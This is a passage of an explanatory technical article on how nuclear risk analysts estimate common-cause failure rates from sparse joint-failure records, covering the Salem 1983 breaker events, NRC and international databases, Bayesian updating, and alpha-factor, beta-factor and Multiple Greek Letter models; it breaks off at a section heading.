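# Sparse common-cause failure data and how they are combined with plentiful component failure data

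## Redundant components and the two kinds of failure record

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components within a short period from a single shared cause. These failures matter most in systems that rely on redundancy, which means installing more components than a task needs so that the task still gets done if one breaks. Nuclear power plants have spare pumps, valves and emergency diesel generators for this reason. Engineers who estimate the safety of these systems have plenty of data on failures of single components but very little on several components failing together. Most methods for combining the two kinds of data come from nuclear power, where analysts have a database of common-cause failures going back to 1980.

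### Why multiplying is not enough

Suppose one pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and a second pump does the same regardless of what happens to the first. Both then fail together once in a million attempts, and with a third such pump, all three fail together once in a billion. This calculation uses P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), which is correct only if the failures are independent. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. Redundant components usually share a design, a maintenance crew and a test procedure, and often a room, so when one fails, the others may be more likely to fail too. *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 manual for collecting these data, notes that dependence often, but not always, makes the joint probability higher than the simple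 product. When it does, an analyst who assumes independence overestimates the system's reliability.

Assuming that redundant components fail independently can cause a large error. The automatic shutdown system of Salem 1, a reactor in New Jersey, has two redundant trip breakers. The risk model in NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* gives the first half of the system a failure probability of 0.0015, and the second half a probability of 0.19 if the first has failed. The probability that both halves fail is therefore about 0.00028. Assuming independence would give 0.0015 squared, or 0.00000225, which is too low by a factor of more than 100.

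People make the same mistake without doing any arithmetic. In May 1983 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet saw the oil gauges for all three engines fall to zero, and told controllers that the gauges must be faulty because the chance of a real triple loss was "almost nil". The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* traces the oil loss to overnight maintenance, when mechanics fitted a part to each engine's oil system without its rubber seals. All three engines stopped before the crew restarted one and landed.

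### What counts as a common-cause failure

NRC's database needs a stricter definition than the one above, because analysts have to decide case by case what goes in. They accept an event if it meets four criteria, which Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give in their current form:

1. Within one system of a single plant, at least two components fail or deteriorate.
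2. They do so within a set period, close enough together to put the system's safety task in doubt.
3. The failures have a single shared cause, and some coupling mechanism exposes the other components to it.
4. The cause is not the failure of equipment outside the component's boundary.

The third criterion has two parts because a cause alone does not produce a joint failure. Abrasive particles in seawater can wear out a pump. They become a common cause when several pumps draw on the same seawater, which is the coupling between them. The NRC manual describes one plant where three of four service water pumps failed this way. Better pumps would reduce failures of every kind, but how often failures come in groups depends mainly on the coupling.

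The fourth criterion depends on the component's boundary, which is a fixed list of the parts that belong to it. For a diesel generator, these are the engine, the generator, the starting air and the output breaker. If two pumps stop because their shared power supply fails, their failures are dependent but do not count as common-cause failures. The risk model already represents the power supply as a separate item, so counting its failure among the pump failures would include it twice. The category is therefore partly made up of leftover dependencies, which nobody foresaw or which would take too much work to model individually, and what it includes depends on the choices of whoever builds the model.

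A clear case of common-cause failure occurred at Salem 1 on 25 February 1983, when two trip breakers failed on the same demand from the same cause. During startup, the water level in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system signalled both breakers to open. The breakers sit in series on the circuit that holds up the control rods, so either one could have shut the reactor down by opening, but neither opened. Operators shut it down by hand 25 seconds later. This worked because the manual signal also drove a second opening device in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not reach. Inside both breakers, a latch had jammed in the attachment that responds to the automatic signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the jamming to wear from improper maintenance.

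### Where joint failures enter a risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates what can go wrong in a plant, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. According to NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the first result for a nuclear plant is the core damage frequency, the expected frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core. Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails. They use a second diagram, the fault tree, to break a system's failure down into component failures. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all paths through the event trees that end in core damage.

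In its analysis of Salem, NRC took the low water level as given, set both breakers to "failed", and left the probability that operators would not shut the reactor down by hand at 0.1. Core damage then required one further failure: of pressure relief in the reactor's cooling circuit (0.0088), of the auxiliary feedwater that removes heat (0.0043), or of the emergency injection of boron, which absorbs neutrons (about 0.01). These probabilities add up to 0.023, which multiplied by 0.1 gives NRC's figure of 0.0023, or about 1 in 430. For a similar transient in which the state of the breakers is not known beforehand, this figure must also be multiplied by 0.00028, the probability that both breakers fail. Any percentage error in that joint failure probability therefore produces the same percentage error in the result.

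In the fault tree, a joint failure is a basic event of its own, beside the failures of the individual components. A system of two components, A and B, fails if each fails separately or if the single event "A and B together" occurs, so its failure probability is roughly

P(system fails) ≈ Q_A × Q_B + Q_AB.

With the Salem figures, the first term makes up less than 1 percent of the total. Nearly all of the total comes from Q_AB, the term with the least data behind it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reported that most of the recent assessments had also found common-cause failures to be significant contributors to core damage frequency. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, still describe them as important contributors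 to risk.

For more than two components, analysts first define a component group, a set of m similar redundant components exposed to the same causes of failure. The number k of them that fail in one event is the event's multiplicity. A group of three has three possible double failures (AB, AC and BC) and one triple failure (ABC), which is the complete failure of the group. The standard models treat all members of a group as equally reliable, so the rule in NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* is that components different enough to need separate failure data should generally not share a group. NRC acknowledges that this rule can separate components that share a cause of failure, such as two unlike diesel generators with the same maintenance crew.

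A component can also fail in more than one way. A standby pump, for example, can fail to start on demand or fail while running. The natural measure is a probability per demand, Q_t, for failures to start and a rate per hour, q_t, for failures while running. Both include every failure of a given component, whether it fails alone or with others. The fault tree also requires the joint failure rate q_k, the rate at which a particular set of k components, and no others, fails together.

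### The two records

Data for q_t accumulate routinely. US plants report component failures to a shared database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. A typical entry describes one failure of one component, including what broke, when, how, and what the staff did about it.

Nobody files joint failures in the same way, so analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the common-cause database for NRC, have to find them. They read the single-component entries together with licensee event reports, which plant operators send to NRC about more complicated events and which often cover several failures. At first they treat every failure as independent. Then they sort the failures by plant, system, component, type of failure and date, and look for clusters. For standby equipment, a cluster means failures no further apart than the interval between tests plus 25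 percent, because a fault in a standby pump can go unnoticed until the next test. The analysts exclude repeated failures of the same component, then read the narratives of the rest and judge whether the failures had one cause. A second analyst checks each event they accept, and an outside reviewer verifies the work.

The narratives do not always show whether failures shared a cause. In one example from the NRC manual, two check valves were binding. The account of the first valve gives a worn hinge pin as the cause, and the account of the second gives misalignment after poor repair instructions. These may be two unrelated faults. Misalignment may also have caused the wear, or two mechanics may have described the same problem, one naming the cause and the other the symptom.

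Salem shows how much thinner the record of joint failures can be than the record of single failures, even when people are paying attention. Both breakers had failed together three days earlier, on 22 February, but operators happened to shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds after the automatic signal, and the investigation concentrated on that. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on the day of the second event, still treated it as impossible to tell which signal had stopped the reactor on the 22nd. Single failures of the same attachment, however, were well documented. The bulletin lists two recent ones at Salem and others at four more plants, and the manufacturer had sent out maintenance advice about the problem in 1974. Without the second event, the first might never have been recorded as a joint failure.

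### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Estimating q_k requires combining a large record with a tiny one. The large record shows how often a component fails, and the small one is needed to estimate how often those failures also involve other components. Ma and colleagues count only 13 joint failures of all kinds at US plants from 2017 to 2020. Most methods for estimating q_k use Bayesian statistics, which has a standard way of combining scarce data with earlier knowledge.

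Someone tosses a bent coin four times and gets three heads. The probability of that result is 0.25 if the coin's probability of heads is 0.5, 0.42 if it is 0.75, and 0.29 if it is 0.9. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result as a function of the coin's probability of heads. It peaks at 0.75, which is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate.

Three heads in four tosses is weak evidence that the coin's chance of heads is 0.75. The prior is a distribution that expresses what someone believed about the coin before the tosses. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior, which expresses what to believe afterward. If experience with other bent coins is worth 20 imaginary tosses, ten of them heads, the posterior average is (10 + 3) / (20 + 4), or 0.54. With 300 heads in 400 tosses, the same prior would give 310 / 420,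 or 0.74, and the imaginary tosses would hardly matter.

Some published figures for nuclear plants are based on very few failures. Only five US reactors have two or more turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. From 2006 to 2020, the database shows no joint failure among these pumps and, depending on the type of failure, either one failure of a single pump or none. For a group of two, Ma and Kvarfordt use a prior in which the share of failure events that disable both pumps (an "alpha factor") averages 2.05 percent. The posterior average is still 2.05 percent where there were no failures, and 1.96 percent where one pump failed alone. Ma and Kvarfordt note that analysts could instead use estimates from other turbine-driven pumps, or from all component types pooled together.

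## Why joint failures are seldom recorded

An empty record like that of the turbine-driven feedwater pumps is common. Ma and Kvarfordt publish estimates for 138 categories of US nuclear equipment, each covering one type of component and one way of failing. Of these, 80 had no joint failures from 2006 to 2020. Joint failures are rare, and analysts divide the few they find among many categories. They also discard older failures, and new ones have become steadily less frequent.

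### One common-cause event for every 28 single failures

*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reports 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures at US plants in the NRC database for 1997 to 2015, or one common-cause event for every 28 independent failures. The United States had roughly 100 reactors in those years, so the average reactor had one common-cause event about every seven years across all the equipment the database covers.

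The ratio of common-cause events to independent failures depends heavily on the cause. Human error produced 67 common-cause events and about 2,121 independent failures, or 1 to 32. Environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, produced 57 common-cause events and 468 independent failures, or 1 to 8. Debris that clogs one water intake can easily clog the next. From 2006 to 2020, extreme conditions clogged travelling screens, the moving filters at a plant's cooling water intake, in 8 common-cause events and 18 independent failures. Motor-driven air compressors failed to start about 176 times in the same period, and none of these were joint failures.

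If a system needs just one working component, it fails only when the whole group fails. Only 56 of the 268 events were complete failures. Analysts call an event a complete failure only if every component in the group failed fully, the failures were practically simultaneous, and the shared cause is certain.

| Components in the group | Common-cause events, 1997–2015 | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|
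| 2 | 61 | 34 |
| 3 | 39 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 35 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 2 |
| 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 268 | 56 |

More than half of the complete failures happened in groups of two, partly because only two components have to fail for the whole group to fail. Groups of four had the most common-cause events, 63, but only two of these were complete failures. Groups of 5, 7, 11, 14 and 16 had 30 events in total, none of them complete failures.

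These zeros are weak evidence that complete failures cannot happen. If 5 percent of common-cause events in groups of 16 were complete in the long run, the chance of seeing none among 14 events would be 0.95^14, or 49 percent. An earlier count, for 1995 to 2005, included one complete failure in a group of 16. It is missing from the later count, which covers different years and may have used different selection rules.

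### Dividing a small record

A risk model needs a separate figure for each type of component and each way it can fail, often within one particular system. Single failures are numerous enough to survive this division, but joint failures often are not. Ma and Kvarfordt's counts for motor-driven pumps that failed to start between 2006 and 2020 show what happens:

| Pumps included | Common-cause events | Independent failures |
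|---|---|---|
| All systems | 4 | 340 |
| Auxiliary feedwater | 1 | 25 |
| High-pressure safety injection | 0 | 42 |
| Component cooling water | 0 | 38 |
| Containment spray | 0 | 17 |

Even the four events in the top row must be split further, because the model uses a separate figure for each multiplicity in each group size.

Reactor trip breakers, the components that failed at Salem, have one of the sparsest failure records. From 2006 to 2020 they had about seven independent failures to open and no joint failures. No joint failures were recorded from 1997 to 2005 either, and the two Salem events of 1983 are too old to be included.

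For some equipment, analysts have almost no failure data left to estimate from. Ma and Kvarfordt dropped 46 categories that had appeared in the previous update, most of them because they had no joint failures and at most two independent failures in the new period. Analysts can recover some events by merging categories, but this mixes equipment that may behave differently.

With so few events, the exact boundary of a category matters a great deal. One category covers pumps that fail to start in normally running systems. It originally had 2 common-cause events and 191 independent failures, but Ma and Kvarfordt found that they had included a standby system by mistake. Removing it left 84 independent failures and no common-cause events.

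### Deciding whether a cause was shared

Every recorded joint failure depends on a judgement like the one about the two binding check valves. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998), the first set of US estimates from the database, lists this judgement among the sources of uncertainty. Coding rules and repeated reviews reduce the differences between analysts, but Ma and colleagues (2021) still describe identifying events as a matter of engineering judgement. To decide whether two failures came close enough together to matter, analysts also have to assume what the plant would have needed the equipment to do, and for how long.

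If analysts miss a shared cause, they count a double failure as two independent failures, so the small record of joint failures loses one event and the large record of independent failures gains two. If they see a shared cause where there was none, the reverse happens. Either mistake distorts the small record far more. One wrong decision about the four joint failures to start changes that count by 25 percent, while two extra entries among 340 independent failures change that count by less than 1 percent. Analysts can give a doubtful event partial weight, which reduces the effect of a mistake, but they still have to choose the weight.

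### The decline since 1997

Common-cause events at US plants have become much less frequent. Ma and Kvarfordt give these totals:

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The yearly totals already add up to 348 by 2011, compared with the 268 events counted up to 2015 in the 2021 report, mainly because the two counts follow different selection rules. The most common type of event in the yearly totals was a setting that had drifted out of its permitted range, for example when several relief valves would have opened at slightly the wrong pressure. Analysts leave these events out when they estimate the probability of joint failure, and the count of 268 excludes them too.

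The decline could mean that joint failures have become rarer, or that plants and analysts now record fewer of those that happen. Every period in the table comes after 1997, when a new industry reporting system made comparisons with earlier years doubtful, so that change does not explain the decline. Plant closures do not explain much of it either, since they reduced the number of US reactors by only about a tenth. Some events from the last years may have entered the database after Ma and Kvarfordt extracted their data in August 2021, but the decline had been under way for two decades by then.

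A harder possibility to exclude is that plants gradually reported fewer failures of every kind. Ma and Kvarfordt's figures for independent failures provide a partial check. They compare 1997–2015 with 2006–2020 for two large pools of data, failures on demand and failures over time. Dividing their counts by the number of years gives these changes:

| Pool | Common-cause events per year | Independent failures per year |
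|---|---|---|
| Failures on demand | 5.6 to 2.9 (down 49%) | 189 to 146 (down 23%) |
| Failures over time | 6.1 to 3.7 (down 40%) | 170 to 140 (down 17%) |

Joint failures fell about twice as fast as single ones, and missing reports could explain much of the difference. Analysts often need two separate reports to recognize a double failure, so the loss of either report can hide it. If plants had stopped reporting a random 23 percent of failures, both reports would survive for only 0.77 squared, or 59 percent, of double failures. The number that analysts could recognize would fall by 41 percent, not far from the observed 49 percent. For failures over time, the same calculation gives a fall of 32 percent, against an observed 40 percent. Missing reports could explain this much of the difference only if the actual number of single failures had not fallen.

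Complete failures are better evidence of a real decline. The loss of a whole group of safety components is hard to overlook, and a single event report to NRC may describe all the failures together. If plants had mainly stopped reporting minor events, complete failures should have held steady while the total fell. Instead they fell just as steeply, from five a year to two in the four years from 2017 to 2020. A large part of the decline is therefore probably real, but these counts don't show how large. A direct test would have the same analysts reread samples of old and recent failure reports, without knowing the dates, and compare how many joint failures they find in each.

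### Why analysts discard old data

Analysts who update the US estimates treat the decline as real. The database goes back to 1980, but the 2003 update used only data from 1985 onward, the 2005 update started with 1991, and the 2009 update started with 1997. Each time, the analysts left out earlier years because those years had many more common-cause events. If plants have since corrected the designs and maintenance practices behind those events, counting the events would overstate the risk at plants today.

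Choosing a starting date by dropping years with many joint failures tends to make the estimate too low, because high counts are partly due to chance. The 2020 update instead uses a rolling window of the most recent 15 years. Ma and Kvarfordt chose this window to match the period already used for component failure rates. They consider it long enough to supply sufficient data and recent enough to reflect current performance.

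A data window that is long enough for single failures may be too short for joint ones. Between the 2015 and 2020 updates, independent failures to start among motor-driven pumps fell by half, from 679 to 340, while common-cause events fell from 21 to 4. For leaking check valves, common-cause events fell from 7 to none, though there were still about 21 independent failures. The new window is only four years shorter, but it leaves out 1997 to 2005, the years with the most events.

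The same thing will happen at each update for as long as the decline continues. NRC and Idaho National Laboratory update the estimates every five years, each time removing five older years of data and adding five new ones. The yearly totals for 2007–2020 add up to 135 common-cause events. If events continue at the 2017–2020 rate, the equally long period 2012–2025 will have about 73. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues wrote that they planned to use data from 2011 to 2025 for the next update. They call the shrinking number of events one of the biggest challenges for future estimates and think a new method may be necessary.

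### Pooling data across countries

Most countries have too few common-cause failures to analyse on their own, according to the *ICDE Project Report* (2025) from the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. To get more data, several countries set up the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange in 1994, which the agency has hosted since 1997. Its current members are Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report that these countries operate 202 reactors, about 48 percent of the world's total.

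Members contribute descriptions of events, including their causes and repairs. For every component group they have watched, whether or not anything went wrong, they also report how many components it has, how often staff test them, how long the observation lasted and how many independent failures occurred. Analysts need this group data to convert event counts into rates.

The exchange now has 2,197 events, 173 of them complete failures, from 209,430 group-years of observation. A group-year is one component group observed for one year. On average, a group has an event about once in 95 years and a complete failure about once in 1,200 years. The figures differ greatly between types of component:

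| Component | Events | Complete failures | Group-years | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 202 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 838 |
| Check valves | 124 | 15 | 25,048 | 1,670 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 32,497 | 3,250 |
| Circuit breakers | 121 | 7 | 26,467 | 3,781 |

The US estimates for emergency diesel generators draw on six common-cause events from 2006 to 2020, across three failure modes. The 36 complete failures in the exchange provide much more data on how whole groups of generators fail. Chatri and colleagues also report from the pooled data that complete failures come mainly from human actions in design or operation, and less from manufacturing defects.

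The total of 2,197 is not directly comparable with the US counts, however. The exchange accepts any event in which a shared cause impaired at least two components, even if they only showed early signs of a fault. It also allows up to two inspection periods between the impairments, whereas the US rule for standby equipment allows one test interval plus 25 percent. Besides the 173 complete failures, the exchange has 267 partial ones, in which at least two components failed fully but others in the group did not. The other 1,757 events, or 80 percent of the total, are neither. The US also belongs to the exchange, so adding the international events to the US record would count some of them twice.

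Countries have not always agreed on what data to collect or how to interpret them. *General Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Johanson, Rasmuson and colleagues, 2004) calls these differences a serious obstacle to using another country's data. The exchange has common coding guidelines for each type of component, and a central operator checks contributions against them. Members usually begin exchanging data on a component 1.5 to 2 years after the first draft of its guideline, and publish a report 2 to 4 years after that.

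Outside analysts can read the reports but not the underlying records, which are confidential. A country gets access to the records by contributing its own data, however few reactors it has. For instance, a country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can see everyone else's for that component and period. Members may use the data in their own risk assessments, but so far the exchange's analyses have been mostly qualitative. Guidance on estimating probabilities from the data is still in preparation.

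Even an international record contains few complete failures for some equipment. Main steam isolation valves have one in 3,885 group-years of observation. Digital control equipment has only 59 group-years and ten events, five of them complete failures. Chatri and colleagues expect this equipment to become more common in existing plants and important in new designs.

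## Separating how often components fail from how many fail together

Records of joint failures are usually too sparse for analysts to estimate a joint failure rate just by counting. The standard models instead multiply the component failure rate, which analysts usually know much better, by a fraction, so the joint failure data are needed only to estimate that fraction.

### One rate for each multiplicity

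Four components can fail in 15 combinations: four single failures, six pairs, four triples and one failure of all four. The basic parameter model reduces these 15 unknown rates to four by assuming that the components are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two would make no difference. Every pair then has the same joint failure rate q_2, and every triple has the same rate q_3.

Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, explain the model with three components, A, B and C. Component A can fail alone (rate q_1), with B only (q_2), with C only (q_2 again) or with both (q_3). Its total failure rate is therefore

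q_t = q_1 + 2q_2 + q_3.

In a group of m components, A belongs to C(m−1, k−1) different sets of size k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is because A is already in the set, and the other k−1 members come from the remaining m−1 components. The general formula is

q_t = Σ C(m−1, k−1) q_k,

with the sum running from k = 1 to m.

Troffaes and colleagues assume that failures follow a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a constant average rate, and that repair is immediate. Two independent Poisson processes never produce failures at exactly the same instant. If components failed independently, q_2 and all the higher rates would be zero, so these rates measure dependence. They don't identify its cause, because bad maintenance and abrasive seawater both add to q_2. An analyst who knew every shared cause and its rate could model the causes one by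 one and would not need the basic parameter model.

Real components are only roughly exchangeable. A worn pump, for instance, fails alone more often than a new one beside it. Troffaes and colleagues note that analysts can drop the assumption of exchangeability, but the formulas then become much more complicated. Estimating separate rates for all 15 combinations would also spread the few recorded joint failures even more thinly.

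Even four rates are hard to measure directly. Joint failures are few, and calculating a rate also requires the number of hours or demands in which the failures could have occurred. Stott, Britton and colleagues point out in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a comparison of nuclear and aerospace methods, that the US common-cause data do not include the number of demands. Analysts have to reconstruct it from plant records and assumptions about how staff test the equipment.

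### Alpha factors

The alpha factor α_k is the fraction of failure events in a group that involve exactly k components. Analysts can estimate it without knowing the number of hours or demands over which the events were collected. If 2 of 31 events were double failures, the estimate of α_2 is 2/31. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe the model built on these fractions as one of the most widely adopted.

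In a group of three, single failures happen at rate 3q_1, because any of the three components can be the one that fails. Double failures happen at rate 3q_2, because there are three pairs, and triple failures happen at rate q_3. The total rate of failure events, Λ, is the sum:

Λ = 3q_1 + 3q_2 + q_3.

The alpha factors are the shares of this total:

α_1 = 3q_1/Λ, α_2 = 3q_2/Λ, α_3 = q_3/Λ.

For a group of m components, the same reasoning gives

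α_k = C(m, k) q_k / Σ C(m, j) q_j.

A fault tree needs the q_k, so analysts also have to convert in the other direction. The way to do this is to count failed components in two ways. Each of the three components fails at rate q_t, so component failures in the group happen at rate 3q_t. They also happen at the rate of events multiplied by the average number of components per event, which is Λ(α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3). Setting the two equal gives

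Λ = 3q_t / (α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3).

The rate of triple failures is q_3 = α_3Λ. The three pairs share the rate α_2Λ equally, so q_2 = α_2Λ/3, and similarly q_1 = α_1Λ/3. For any group size, the conversion is

q_k = kα_k q_t / [C(m−1, k−1) Σ jα_j].

The sum Σ jα_j is the average number of components that fail per event. Dividing kα_k by this sum gives the share of a component's failures that happen in events of size k. Dividing again by C(m−1, k−1) spreads that share evenly over the sets of size k that include the component.

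*Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Events using ICDE Data* (Yu, Pandey and colleagues, 2014) provides counts that can serve as a check. Over 18 years, 17 groups of four motor-operated valves had 18 single failures to open, 2 double failures, 10 triple failures and 1 complete failure. These 31 events involved 56 valve failures, or 1.81 per event. Joint failures are unusually common in these data because Yu and colleagues counted degraded valves as failed.

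The valves were observed for 14,688 valve-months, so q_t is 56/14,688, or 0.0038 per month. With α_4 = 1/31, the conversion formula gives a complete failure rate of 0.00027 per month. Dividing the one complete failure by 3,672 group-months gives exactly the same figure, because the formula only rearranges the counts when both inputs come from the same record. It is useful when q_t comes from a larger record, or from one more representative of the plant in question.

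### A worked example with four pumps

Suppose each of four pumps fails to start once in 1,000 demands, so Q_t = 0.001. For failures on demand, the conversion formula is the same, with probabilities Q in place of the rates q. Take alpha factors of 0.9795, 0.0136, 0.00435 and 0.0025, which are of the size that analysts obtain from pooled US records. The average number of pumps failing per event is then 1.03, and the formula gives these results:

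| Pumps failing together | Alpha factor | Possible sets | Failures of one particular set, per million demands | Failures of any set of this size, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9795 | 4 | 951 | 3,805 |
| 2 | 0.0136 | 6 | 8.8 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.00435 | 4 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

All four pumps fail together in 9.7 of every million demands, or about 1 in 100,000. If the pumps failed independently, the probability would be 0.001 to the fourth power, or 1 in a trillion, which is about ten million times smaller.

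The group can also fail through a coincidence, such as a shared failure of three pumps and a separate failure of the fourth. That combination can occur in four ways, with a total probability of about 0.016 per million, less than 0.2 percent of the group's overall failure probability. Coincidences among smaller sets are even rarer. Nearly the whole result therefore depends on α_4, the fraction of failure events that disable all four pumps, which is one in 400.

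### How far the two estimates are independent

Analysts would like to estimate the component failure rate from one record and the alpha factors from another, without either estimate affecting the other. This separation is exact for the event rate Λ but only approximate for q_t.

Yu and colleagues treat the events of each multiplicity as a separate Poisson process. Failures of exactly k components then happen in the group at rate α_kΛ. Over an observation time T, the probability of seeing n_1 single failures, n_2 double failures and so on is a product of Poisson terms:

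Π e^(−α_kΛT) (α_kΛT)^(n_k) / n_k!

The alpha factors add up to 1 and the counts add up to N, so the exponentials combine into e^(−ΛT) and the powers of ΛT into (ΛT)^N. Multiplying and dividing by N! then splits the product into two factors:

[e^(−ΛT) (ΛT)^N / N!] × [N! / (n_1! n_2! … n_m!) × Π α_k^(n_k)].

The first factor is the Poisson probability of N events in total, and its only unknown is Λ. The second is a multinomial probability, which extends the coin-toss calculation to more than two outcomes, and its only unknowns are the alpha factors. The total number of events therefore gives no information about how they divide among the multiplicities, although more events allow a more precise estimate of the alpha factors. If Λ and the alpha factors are independent in the prior, they are also independent in the posterior.

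However, the conversion formula uses q_t, and q_t depends on both:

q_t = (Λ/m) Σ jα_j.

If the ten triple valve failures had been single failures, there would still have been 31 events, and the estimate of Λ would be the same. But only 36 valves would have failed instead of 56, which would reduce q_t by 36 percent.

The effect is much smaller when joint failures are rare. In the pump example, doubling α_2, α_3 and α_4 while keeping Λ fixed raises the average number of failures per event from 1.03 to 1.06. That increases Q_t by about 3 percent, while the probability that all four pumps fail together doubles.

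Analysts seldom derive q_t from Λ. Troffaes and colleagues estimate it directly as M/T, where M is the number of failures of a component in time T, and use a Poisson distribution for M. The Poisson distribution is exact for a single component. If the record covers several components from the same group, one joint event adds several failures, so the count varies more than a Poisson count. With the alpha factors from the pump example, the variance of the count is about 8 percent larger than the Poisson variance, and with those for the valves it is 2.4 times the Poisson variance.

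The same event can also affect both estimates, because US analysts find joint failures among the single-component reports. Since events average 1.03 failures each, treating the estimates as independent introduces little error.

A more serious problem can arise when analysts combine alpha factors from the whole industry with a failure rate from one plant. Suppose the plant buys better pumps that have half as many single failures, but debris at the water intake still disables several pumps at once as often as before. The measured q_t falls by almost half. With unchanged alpha factors, the estimated joint failure rates fall by the same proportion, although the true rates have not changed.

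The fraction of joint failures also changes over time. Recorded joint failures at US plants have fallen about twice as fast as single ones.

### Beta factors and Multiple Greek Letters

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, covers two models besides the alpha factor model. Both divide up a component's failures, whereas alpha factors divide up a group's failure events.

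The beta factor model, which Stott and colleagues date to 1975, is the simplest. The parameter β is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with others, and the model assumes that every shared failure disables the whole group. This gives

q_1 = (1 − β) q_t and q_m = βq_t,

with all the rates in between equal to zero. Only one fraction has to come from the joint failure record.

The Multiple Greek Letter model adds a parameter for each further component. In a group of four, β is the probability that a component's failure involves at least one other component. If it does, γ is the probability that at least three components have failed in total. If at least three have failed, δ is the probability that all four have. The rates are

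- q_1 = (1 − β) q_t
- q_2 = β(1 − γ) q_t / 3
- q_3 = βγ(1 − δ) q_t / 3
- q_4 = βγδq_t

The divisor of 3 appears because each component belongs to three pairs and three triples. For the four pumps, β is 0.049, γ is 0.46 and δ is 0.43. With these values, the model reproduces all the probabilities in the table. The Greek letters and the alpha factors contain the same information, so an analyst can convert either set into the other.

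β is the fraction of a component's failures that occur in joint events, which is easy to confuse with the fraction of events that are joint. In the pump example, only 2 percent of events are joint, but they account for 4.9 percent of each pump's failures, because an event that disables four pumps is one event but four pump failures. Using 2 percent for β would make the estimated joint failure rates less than half as large as they should be.

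The beta factor model, often regarded as cautious, can overstate or understate risk depending on how many components the system needs. With β = 0.049, it gives a probability of 49 per million that all four pumps fail together, five times the figure in the table. If one pump is enough, the model therefore overstates the risk. If the system needs three pumps, any two failures disable it. The table gives 79 joint failures of two or more pumps per million demands, but the model still gives only 49 because it groups the same number of shared pump failures into fewer, larger events. Its estimate is then more than a third too low.

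Stott and colleagues also describe the binomial failure rate model, which starts from the shocks that cause joint failures. Shocks arrive at rate μ, and each component fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others. One particular set of k components, for k of at least 2, then fails at rate

q_k = μp^k (1 − p)^(m−k).

The binomial failure rate model needs three parameters for a group of any size: the shock rate μ, the probability p that a shock makes a given component fail, and the rate of independent failures. The alpha factor model needs 16 fractions for a group of 16. The binomial model also gives a positive rate for failures of the whole group even if none has been observed, as long as smaller joint failures provide estimates of μ and p. But that rate is only as reliable as the assumption that components respond independently to a shock. Analysts also cannot count the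 shocks directly, because a shock that breaks nothing leaves no record.

### Why it matters whether analysts count events or components

Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, prefer alpha factors to Multiple Greek Letters because analysts can estimate alpha factors directly from failures found in tests. Each failure event counts as one observation for alpha factors, however many components fail in it. The Greek letters are fractions of component failures, so analysts can easily make the mistake of counting each failed component as a separate observation, which makes the data look more informative than they are.

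Yu and colleagues' groups of two valves had 36 single failures and one double failure. Two of the 38 valve failures were shared, so the estimate of β is 2/38, or 5.3 percent. Both shared failures came from the same event, so they are not independent trials. Treating the 37 events as the trials, and converting from α_2 to β, gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. This is about 40 percent larger than the 3.6 percentage points obtained by treating the 38 failures as independent.

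The discrepancy grows with the number of components that fail together. If analysts count a complete failure of four components as four independent observations, the relative standard error of the estimate for rare complete failures is about half what it should be. A Bayesian analysis with these inflated counts would produce too narrow a posterior and give the prior too little weight.

An analyst can still use the Greek letters β, γ and δ with the correct uncertainty by estimating the alpha factors from events, describing their uncertainty with a distribution, and converting the whole distribution to the Greek letters.

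### Simultaneous and staggered testing

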